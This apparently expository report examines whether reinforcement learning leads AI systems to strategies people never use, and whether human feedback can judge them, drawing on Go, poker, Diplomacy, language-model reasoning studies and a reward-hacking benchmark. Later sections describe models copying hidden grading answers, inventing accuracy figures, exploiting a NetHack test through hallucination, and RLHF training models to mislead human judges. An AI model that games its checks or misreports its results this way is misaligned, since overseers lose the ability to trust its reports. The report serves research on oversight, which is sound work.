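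A small preference for typical answers can have a large effect after training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues model the reward as an answer's true value plus α times the logarithm of its original probability. If several answers are equally good, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives each one a probability proportional to

(original probability)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose that before training, a model tells a familiar joke 80% of the time and an equally good but odd one 20% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and training raises the familiar joke's share to 94%. If α is twice β, its share rises to 98.5%. The estimates from HelpSteer can't go directly into this formula, because they use the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. But the calculation shows why a perfectly accurate reward model wouldn't solve the problem, since it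 would reproduce the annotators' preference and training would amplify it.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more labels from similar annotators wouldn't remove the preference either. It also finds that a loss of variety isn't inevitable, since some models trained on demonstrations gave answers that were more varied than the demonstrations themselves.

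Annotators' caution may give developers only limited protection against strange behavior. It could lead a reward model to give low scores to odd repairs as well as odd jokes, but the preference is modest even for answers that people have seen, and the reward model may not extend it to very different ones. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a reward model did only slightly better than guessing on responses unlike its training data. Annotators' caution also works against good ideas that look odd. A strategy like AlphaGo's Move 37 might lose a comparison with a conventional move unless the annotators could see how the game ended.

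### When tests, rubrics and AI judges supply the reward

Much of what researchers now call preference data contains no human preferences. Melikidze and colleagues describe how UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, takes four models' answers to each request, asks an AI judge to score them, and pairs the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three. Training for Olmo 3, an open language model, used a method that needs no judge. It pairs an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumes that the large model's answer is better. Nobody has to read either answer, so the label doesn't indicate whether a particular strategy is acceptable.

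AI judges may share people's preference for the familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges that seem to favor their own writing actually favor any text they find easy to predict. The 2026 paper's own experiments suggest that training on feedback is not the main cause of this preference, since it made models' writing more predictable but barely changed how strongly they favored predictable writing as judges.

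Automatic tests change the problem more. If a test supplies the reward, it scores every attempt the agent makes at strategy C, however rare C was in the human labels, so the labeling gap seems to disappear.

However, if C passes the test but breaks something else, the data will contain thousands of labels marking C as a success. Coverage then depends less on which behaviors the data contain than on which of their effects someone thought to check. People who write a test usually anticipate certain solutions and the ways those solutions tend to fail. A new kind of solution can fail in a way they never considered, as the CodeStory patch did when it let imaginary coordinates through.

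Rubrics have the same weakness. A rubric for software repairs might include criteria for whether the error is gone, whether the code is readable and whether the change is small. Strategy C could do well on all three. A rubric writer who has seen only ordinary repairs, and never C, may not think to add a criterion about disabled checks.

Some developers combine several kinds of reward, and disagreement between the scores could expose behavior that the human feedback does not cover. The method in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses fixed rules to add together a rubric score, an overall score and the results of code checks, but it has no special way to handle severe disagreement. If two scores are high and one is very low, the developer might learn more by showing the answer to a person than by averaging the scores.

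### What laboratories do not disclose

The leading companies publish little about their current feedback data, so none of this shows how narrow those data are. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents about six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. He looked for ten kinds of information, including how the companies chose requests, who the annotators were and how many comparisons they made.

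The early papers answered many of these questions, but later ones often did not. OpenAI reported collecting more comparisons for GPT-4 but did not say how many or what they covered. Chalkidis found no further details for OpenAI's later models. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 work, but he found no figures for the human feedback behind any later Claude model. He found neither the amount of preference data for Google's Gemini models nor how Google filtered it.

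The companies may have much broader data than they have published. They now train agents that use software for hours, and they could be paying experts to review what those agents do. They could also be relying mostly on tests and AI judges, in which case people may see a smaller share of the behavior than they did in 2022. Anthropic's 2026 system card confirms that people still choose between the models' outputs. To judge how much behavior those choices cover, outsiders would need to know how many involve agents' actions, how recent the agents are, and whether anyone looks for unusual strategies to include.

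Even full access to the data might not reveal every gap. Anthropic could inspect all its own training environments, but it had never tested the combination of conditions that led to the 2026 security incidents.

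## Whether training produces behavior people do not perform

Gaps in the feedback data matter mainly if training leads systems to do things that people don't. A coding agent that writes only ordinary repairs, for example, doesn't need a label for strategy C. The clearest evidence that training has this effect comes from games.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press on it from the side nearer the center. Players learn early that this move belongs on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth.

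AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to choose any given move. It then improved by playing against itself. For Move 37, DeepMind reported an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because what it had learned from its own games, together with its search through possible continuations, favored the move.

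*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), collects first-hand accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo and was in Seoul for its match against Lee Sedol, recalls that when AlphaGo played one move, Go players thought the person placing its stones might have made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the game to the others fell silent, then spent some time looking for a reason for the move. The group remained unsure for an hour or two how the game would go. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

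Silver calls Move 37 brilliant, credits it with winning the game, and says people now consider it a reasonable way to play. Go programs stronger than AlphaGo rate the move as good, but they rate other moves as about equally good, and their estimate of who is winning hardly changes over the next few moves. A recent version of KataGo gives Move 37 a probability of about 25% before searching ahead.

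Move 37 is good evidence that training can lead a system to do things people don't, but weaker evidence that playing such a move decided that game. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a human choice at most ten times as likely, which would have raised the chance of this move from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 1,000. It would still have done nearly as well in this position, because there were good moves that people do play.

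### What self-play found in Go and poker

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In the corners of the board, Go players follow standard sequences of moves that people have refined over thousands of years. According to Silver, the program found these sequences over 40 days of training and later dropped some of them in favor of its own variations, which professional players now study.

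The order of these discoveries matters for anyone who checks a system during training. Partway through training, much of AlphaGo Zero's corner play was familiar, and an observer might have concluded that self-play produces the same moves as human experience. The program departed from the human sequences later, after it had become strong enough to improve on them.

Because the rules of Go determine the winner, each game gave AlphaGo Zero a correct label for whatever it had tried, including sequences no person had ever seen. Positions a program never reaches in self-play still go unlabeled, which is how an amateur beat KataGo.

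Poker has the same kind of automatic reward, since the chips show who won. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players can bet as much as they have. Libratus had developed its strategy by playing against itself. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown explains that people usually size their bets relative to the pot. With $100 in the pot, a player might bet $25 to $100, or $150 when feeling adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000.

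Such an overbet is hard to answer because a program that mixes strong hands and bluffs in the right proportion can bluff more often with huge bets than with ordinary ones. A player who faces a $100 bet into a $100 pot risks $100 to win $200, so calling is profitable if the bettor is bluffing more than a third of the time. If the bet is $10,000, the player risks $10,000 to win $10,100, and calling is profitable only if the bettor is bluffing almost half the time. The professionals sometimes sat for five minutes with the second-best possible hand, not knowing what to do. They lost even though the researchers gave them a record of all of Libratus's hands at the end of each day.

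Before Libratus, weak players made overbets all the time, for no good reason, and Brown thinks strong players avoided them partly because of this association. Libratus's choice of when to overbet, and with which hands, was new. A system trained to imitate good players would have learned not to overbet, and a judge comparing two ways to play a hand might well have taken the overbet for a beginner's mistake. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

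### Surprising strategies outside Go and poker

Meta's program Diplodocus (2022) played a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. Meta trained it with a penalty for departing from a model of human play, so it is a fair test of whether such a penalty keeps a system within strategies people already use.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, told Dharna and colleagues that the Diplomacy-playing AI Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power in the early game. People play Germany with armies, because fleets can do little to defend it. The strategy relied on France not attacking Germany's weak western border. Most players controlling France didn't attack, because a Germany full of fleets didn't look threatening. In another game, Diplodocus played England and gave up all its home territory, so it couldn't build new units. It later retook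 the territory and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra suspects that experienced players would do better on average if they copied the German opening, but he doesn't play it in full. He dislikes the thought of throwing away a game he could have done well in. Training rewarded Diplodocus for its average result, while people tend to guard against things going wrong. In a board game this caution may only lower their average, but a company that one disaster could ruin may have good reason to be cautious.

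A similar difference appeared when DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of a real tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had doubted was possible. But it used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, and this use put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy and asked the researchers not to use it again. The researchers then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

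The controller kept the plasma stable, which was what its reward measured, but it strained the coils. The reward didn't account for that strain, and no engineer would have thought to mention it because no engineer would have used the coils that way. Staying close to human practice would have avoided the strain.

Other new behavior is useless. One standard test for AI agents in the dungeon game NetHack is to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that passed this test 40% of the time, far more often than earlier agents. They found that it stayed on the first level, hunted for a creature called a yellow mold, and ate it. This causes hallucinations that make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the test counted this as success.

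This agent's reward came partly from a language model's judgment of what counts as progress in NetHack. The researchers suspect that this guidance made the agent better at exploring and led it to rare features of the game that earlier agents had never reached. If so, better exploration helps a system find new loopholes as well as good new strategies.

*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 cases in which training led to new behavior. They come from many kinds of systems, including some that people had designed to stay close to human examples. The paper's writers chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often training leads to new behavior or what share of that behavior is useful.

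### Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but language models begin reinforcement learning after pretraining on huge amounts of human writing. The later training may therefore only make them better at choosing among things they could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at the same problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on any one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

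1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, has a 1% chance per attempt on each of two problems. Training raises its chance to 60% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, which looks like a large gain in ability. But average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%, because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

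Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 821 competition mathematics problems it had not trained on. Training rewarded the model for correct final answers.

| Amount of reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
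| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Results were similar for programming, for problems with pictures, and for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained model also solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

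A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number without understanding the problem, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's working for the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass every test.

The researchers concluded that the training didn't teach new ways of reasoning. A language model can produce a vast number of texts, and most that depart far from what it learned in pretraining are nonsense and receive no reward. Training therefore mainly reinforces solutions that pretraining already made fairly likely. AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go, had far fewer options at each step and no pretraining to constrain it. The researchers expected that better exploration, or tasks in which a model acts repeatedly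 and sees the results, might change this.

A KL penalty did not stop the model from losing solutions during training. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main comparison of training methods. When they added a weak one, the model did about as well on its first attempt as it did without the penalty, but it solved far fewer problems when given 128 attempts.

Even if this conclusion holds in general, a behavior the base model already produces can be almost absent from the labels. Suppose a base model tries an odd kind of repair once in 250 attempts. Graders who compare two repairs for each bug will see it in fewer than 1% of their comparisons. Reinforcement learning could make it the agent's usual repair, and by the pass@256 measure the behavior would not be new, since the base model could already do it.

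The finding is more reassuring about how strange the behavior is likely to be. A base model learns from human writing, so most of what it produces within a few hundred attempts probably resembles something people do.

### Problems that the starting model never solved

A better test of whether training can add a strategy uses problems that the starting model never solves, no matter how many times it tries. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such problems for a benchmark called DELTA. One group is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the colored marks on a tape. The researchers invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

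One experiment used a type of puzzle in which the factory should accept a tape only if it contains a certain pattern of colors. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After 12,800 failures, its success rate is probably below about 1 in 4,300 if the puzzles are about equally hard.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, they all get the same score, so there is nothing to reinforce. The researchers therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled, with almost no complete solutions.

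The second stage of training rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it solved nearly all of them, including the test puzzles. Partial credit in the first stage had brought the model close enough to a solution that it occasionally found one by chance, which the second stage could then reinforce.

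Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled all of their model's training data. They made up rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They trained a small model from scratch on random chains of single rewrites, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a given letter.

The model had to finish within 256 tokens. It could solve easier problems one step at a time within this limit, but it had to find shortcuts for the harder ones. With the two rules above, for example, it could turn "bae" directly into "a" instead of going through "bc". Because the researchers knew every rule, a program could check whether each shortcut was valid.

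Before reinforcement learning, the model solved no problems from the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although the training problems included none from those groups. The model first got better at single steps, and only later began to combine them and reuse the combinations it had found.

The reward covered only the format and the final letter, so a model could also have earned it with an invalid shortcut. A second model, trained to copy its own successful attempts, kept using many invalid shortcuts because it copied every step of those attempts. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts. It made steps less likely if they were more common in failures than in successes, and most of the invalid shortcuts disappeared.

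The model still needed some experience of consecutive reductions in pretraining before it could learn to merge them. When the random chains rarely contained several reductions in a row, reinforcement learning hardly ever produced the combined steps, even if the total number of reductions was the same.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. They taught the model to remove one element of a circuit at a time, using symbols whose meaning it didn't know beforehand. Reinforcement learning again led it to combine steps. It also learned to replace "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. Nobody had shown it this simplification, and no training problem required it. The model applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

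*OMEGA*, by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that a standard method can solve, then tested it on similar-looking problems where that method fails or takes far too long. In one set of training problems, the model has to count the words that can be formed from a few letters, which it can do by listing the cases. The matching test problems are much easier to solve by counting too many words and subtracting the ones that break the rules.

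Accuracy rose sharply on the familiar problems but stayed low on those that needed a new idea, often at 0%. In the one setting with a clear gain, of 10 percentage points, the model still used the old method, which worked on a few easy cases. On the unusual problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, apparently because training had made the model more likely to stick to the standard method.

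| Study | Starting model on the test problems | After reinforcement learning | Did training call for the new strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Solved most of them in 256 attempts | More first-attempt successes, fewer problems solved in total | Not necessarily |
| DELTA | Solved none in 128 attempts | Solved nearly all | Yes, after a stage with partial credit |
| Rewriting letters | Solved none of the hardest in 1,024 attempts | Could solve such problems in 16 attempts | Yes, on somewhat easier problems |
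| *OMEGA* | Solved few in most settings | Little or no improvement | No |

The last column probably explains much of the disagreement. In *OMEGA*, the standard method earned full reward throughout training, so the reward gave no advantage to finding another. The experiment tests whether a model will invent a strategy when it first needs one, not whether training can produce one. In *DELTA* and the letter experiment, the familiar approach earned no reward on the hard problems, and the researchers provided a gradual path toward an approach that did.

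These successes involve small models and artificial tasks, and the strategies are new only to the models. A person who knows the rules can solve the factory puzzles, and people combine routine steps into one all the time. The experiments refute the claim that reinforcement learning can never teach a model a strategy it almost never used before that training, but they don't show a language model going beyond what people already do.

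A bad strategy could develop in the same gradual way. A coding agent that earns partial credit for each test it passes might find a trick that works on one test, then extend it to the rest. At the start of training, its chance of cheating on every test at once could have been too close to zero for any reviewer to see it happen.

### New mathematics

Language models can do things no person has managed to do. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with the right spacing, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* in The Decoder (May 2026).

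The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any point. According to the conjecture, another set of polynomial formulas can then undo the whole map. By July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

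The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. To verify it, one computes the determinant and checks that the formulas send two different points to the same place, which means no map can undo them. Mathematicians had failed to find such formulas for more than 80 years.

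If brute force was unlikely to succeed, something must have guided the search toward promising formulas. Neither result shows whether that guidance came from pretraining, from reinforcement learning or from the people who set the task. To find out, researchers would have to give the same problem to the model from before reinforcement learning, as Yue and colleagues did with easier problems. The source does not affect whether AI systems stay within what people do, because the models settled both conjectures, which people had tried to do for decades.

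In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by contrast, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models more ordinary tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

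Both findings can be true of the same models. One correct argument is enough to settle a mathematical conjecture, and a reliable check can pick it out from any number of failed ones, so success depends on a model's best attempt. Epoch AI graded the work a model submitted, which depends on its typical attempt. A model whose ideas are usually conventional can still occasionally produce an original one, which will be useful if there is a way to recognize it.

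Where a reliable check exists, developers have the means and incentive to search for unfamiliar solutions, and they need little human judgment of each one. On work that people have to judge, current models' usual output seems to be closer to what people already do. This helps human feedback as long as developers use the models' ordinary output. However, long searches against a reward model would also pick out the rare attempts, without a reliable check on them.

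### Whether reward hacking is new behavior or familiar cheating

Reward hacking is the new behavior that developers most want to avoid. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 language models do it when an honest solution is available. The models worked as agents on tasks such as searching logs, cleaning data, making programs faster and reconstructing missing records. Their instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A program replayed the record of each run and checked for six kinds of exploit, including reading hidden answers, changing the code that measures the result, and skipping required steps.

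Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on demonstrations and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone.

| Type of task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Searching logs | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Making programs faster | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstructing records | 0.5% | 13.5% |
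| Overall | 0.6% | 13.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the overall rates, 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%, are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. But as Thaman acknowledges, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, but it also had no demonstrations of how an assistant should behave, and their absence may explain some of the gap.

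Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed the same tendency, and those that relied more on reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning had higher rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9% of runs and its o3 in 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which also had reinforcement learning, used none on the standard tasks, so this kind of training does not inevitably lead to high rates.

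Any teacher or auditor would recognize these exploits. In one log task, o3 was supposed to search 50 megabytes of records for certain entries. It found a file in the folder with answers meant for the grading program, and copied them. In a data task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program and saw that a submission needed only a model file and three numbers. It then made up plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty file. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints."

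People have long copied answer keys and made up results. Pretraining data includes descriptions of this behavior, often in texts that condemn it. Reviewers would recognize it if they saw the record of what the agent did, so this is mostly a labeling gap, which can be filled under the first view. They might not recognize it from the finished work alone, because the invented numbers were plausible. Reviewers therefore need to see the agent's actions as well as its answer.

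The NetHack agent's trick seems less familiar. Some human players cheat, but hallucinating until a random monster resembles the Oracle isn't a known way to do it, and nobody had thought to test for it. The trick relied on a detail in how one test recognized success. More capable systems may find more such tricks, since they can explore further and know more about how software works.

The benchmark can't show how common such tricks already are, because its program detects six kinds of exploit that people had thought of in advance. Thaman read 50 runs in which the program had found no exploits, and he found none either, but he warns that it may not recognize new strategies from future models. The program would then count a run with an unfamiliar exploit as honest, so the measured rates mostly cover familiar kinds of cheating.

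Models also cheated more when honest work was harder. Thaman made the tasks more demanding, with larger files and tighter limits, without adding new ways to cheat. R1-Zero's cheating rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% and V3's from 0.6% to 3.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5's from zero to 1.2%. These last two increases are too small to be significant on their own, but no model's rate fell. A developer who checks for reward hacking only on easy tasks may underestimate how often it will happen on hard ones.

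Thaman closed the known loopholes by hiding the grading files, protecting the code that measured results, and checking each step more strictly. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks they solved correctly stayed about the same. But this approach only works for loopholes that someone has thought of or seen a system use.

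## Whether people can judge unfamiliar behavior once they see it

When OpenAI's o3 copied an answer file instead of searching the logs, anyone who read the record of its run could see that it had cheated. Showing people more of what AI systems do fills gaps in human feedback like this one. It helps much less when people can see a new strategy and still not know whether to approve of it. They then need help judging it, such as a critic's objections in a debate, or the system needs limits.

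### The argument that people can't check superhuman plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took a pessimistic view in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), while AlphaGo was still playing Lee Sedol. He argues that people can't predict AlphaGo's moves because the program considers more possibilities than they have time for. He adds that even after seeing a move, they often can't tell that it is strong, because they lack the knowledge to work out what it will lead to, and thinking faster wouldn't give them that knowledge.

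Professionals who analyzed AlphaGo's first two games against Lee thought that it was making mistakes and that the games turned in its favor only late. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been shrinking all along. A person who is winning at Go usually has a visible lead in territory, so professionals look for one. AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so its advantage didn't show.

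Yudkowsky compares the professionals to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house and has unlimited time to consider designs. A plan to run water through the house and let it evaporate might look promising, since sweat cools the skin. A diagram of an air conditioner would look like nonsense to anyone who doesn't know how pressure and heat are related. He expects the problem to be worse in the real world than in Go, which has fixed rules that people fully understand. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people can't tell whether an advanced AI's outputs will have good consequences by inspecting them, because the outputs take effect through a world that people only partly understand.

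If he is right, labels on a very capable system's plans would mostly record which plans look like good ones. An overseer who approves each step in advance, as in MONA, would reject the air conditioner design.

AlphaGo then lost the fourth game after some strange moves, and Yudkowsky added a note that this partly invalidated his comments. He concluded that AlphaGo seemed to play many moves that looked stupid because people couldn't follow them, and a few that really were stupid. KataGo's weakness to the ring attack fits this description. Knowing this doesn't make it easier for a professional to judge whether an odd move is brilliant or a blunder.

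The opposing claim is that checking a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assumed this in their 2018 proposal. Many examples support it, including the backflip and the Jacobian counterexample, which took decades to find but is quick to verify. Even the person in the 11th century could judge an air conditioner by standing next to a working one.

But that person would be judging the result, and a developer who waits for results needs failures to be harmless and easy to notice. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons for about 40 years when chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Someone in a room cooled by these refrigerants could tell that the cooling worked, but not what the gases did elsewhere.

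### What machines know and people don't

In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023) draws human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. She places Move 37 in the part of the machine circle that lies outside the human one, and expects many of the harms that surprise people to come from there too.

Kim's example of a concept that is hard to share is the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that grows over time. A foreigner has to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it. Kim thinks the gap between people and machines may be wider than the gap between cultures, because people everywhere have families and want to survive.

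Been Kim warns against treating what humans know and what machines know as the same. For years, researchers tried to explain image classifiers by highlighting the pixels that seemed to affect the result. In 2018, Kim and others found that some of these methods produced almost identical pictures for a trained network and for one whose weights had been randomized. Someone who judged a system by such a picture could feel well informed without having learned anything about it.

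Kim and Yudkowsky agree that machines can contain knowledge that people lack. They disagree about how much of that knowledge people can learn, and Kim's group tested this with chess.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters who had held world championship titles.

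AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, and its search compares possible continuations. The researchers looked for candidate concepts, each defined by a set of weights, most of them zero. The weighted sum of the network's numbers had to stay higher along the continuation AlphaZero chose than along the ones it rejected, or lower if the concept was something AlphaZero avoids. The researchers used only positions where AlphaZero disagreed with an earlier, clearly weaker version of itself, so that the candidates would reflect ideas it had learned late in training.

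They then filtered the candidates in two steps:

1. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in a concept's example positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. A useful concept had to teach it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They checked whether they could reconstruct the weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

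Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both steps. Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so this pass rate of about 2% doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

In the lessons, each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

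| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 25% | 47% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster would have moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, so in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained why it worked.

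Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and did worse on two. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster who considered AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle and rejected it because the opponent could hold on to extra material. AlphaZero gave more weight to space and rated the piece that held the material as badly placed. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another one.

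The results are encouraging, but the study had only four participants and no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have partly prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general.

The players also had AlphaZero's moves as an answer key, which they had good reason to trust because AlphaZero plays better than any person. A grader whose judgments train a system can't check them against that system's own choices. The grandmasters learned to find the moves AlphaZero would choose, but the study didn't test whether they could have caught AlphaZero's mistakes.

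### How professional Go players changed

The largest body of evidence that people can learn from unfamiliar play comes from Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to score each one:

quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

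If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the quality is 97%. Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, a game's first new move was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterward, the difference was about 0.1 points.

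Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorizing the programs' moves, but the professionals seem to have learned something about why those moves work. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes this more likely. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of moves rose by about half a percentage point in the first year and leveled off at two points within two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

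Anthropic and Meta updated their models about weekly while they collected human comparisons, so a model could change many times in the two years its judges might take to catch up. Go players could also use a program to evaluate any position, and every game ended with a clear winner. People who judge a plan for a company's network usually have neither advantage.

### When training makes people worse judges

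Unlike the training of the chess and Go programs in the studies, RLHF rewards responses that people approve of, and some wrong answers win more approval than others.

Suppose graders catch 90% of obvious mistakes and 20% of subtle ones. If 95% of a model's mistakes are obvious, the graders catch about 87% of all its mistakes, and the developer might reasonably trust them. Training then makes obvious mistakes rare, because graders penalize them. Once 90% of the remaining mistakes are subtle, the same graders catch only 27% of them all. This drop is a sign of progress if the total number of mistakes has fallen, but a problem if subtle mistakes have replaced the obvious ones.

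Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this happens with ordinary training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. People then judged 250 outputs from before reinforcement learning and 250 from after, without knowing which were which.

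For the questions, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to choose between two answers. They could read the passage and the model's argument, and they earned twice as much for choosing correctly. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

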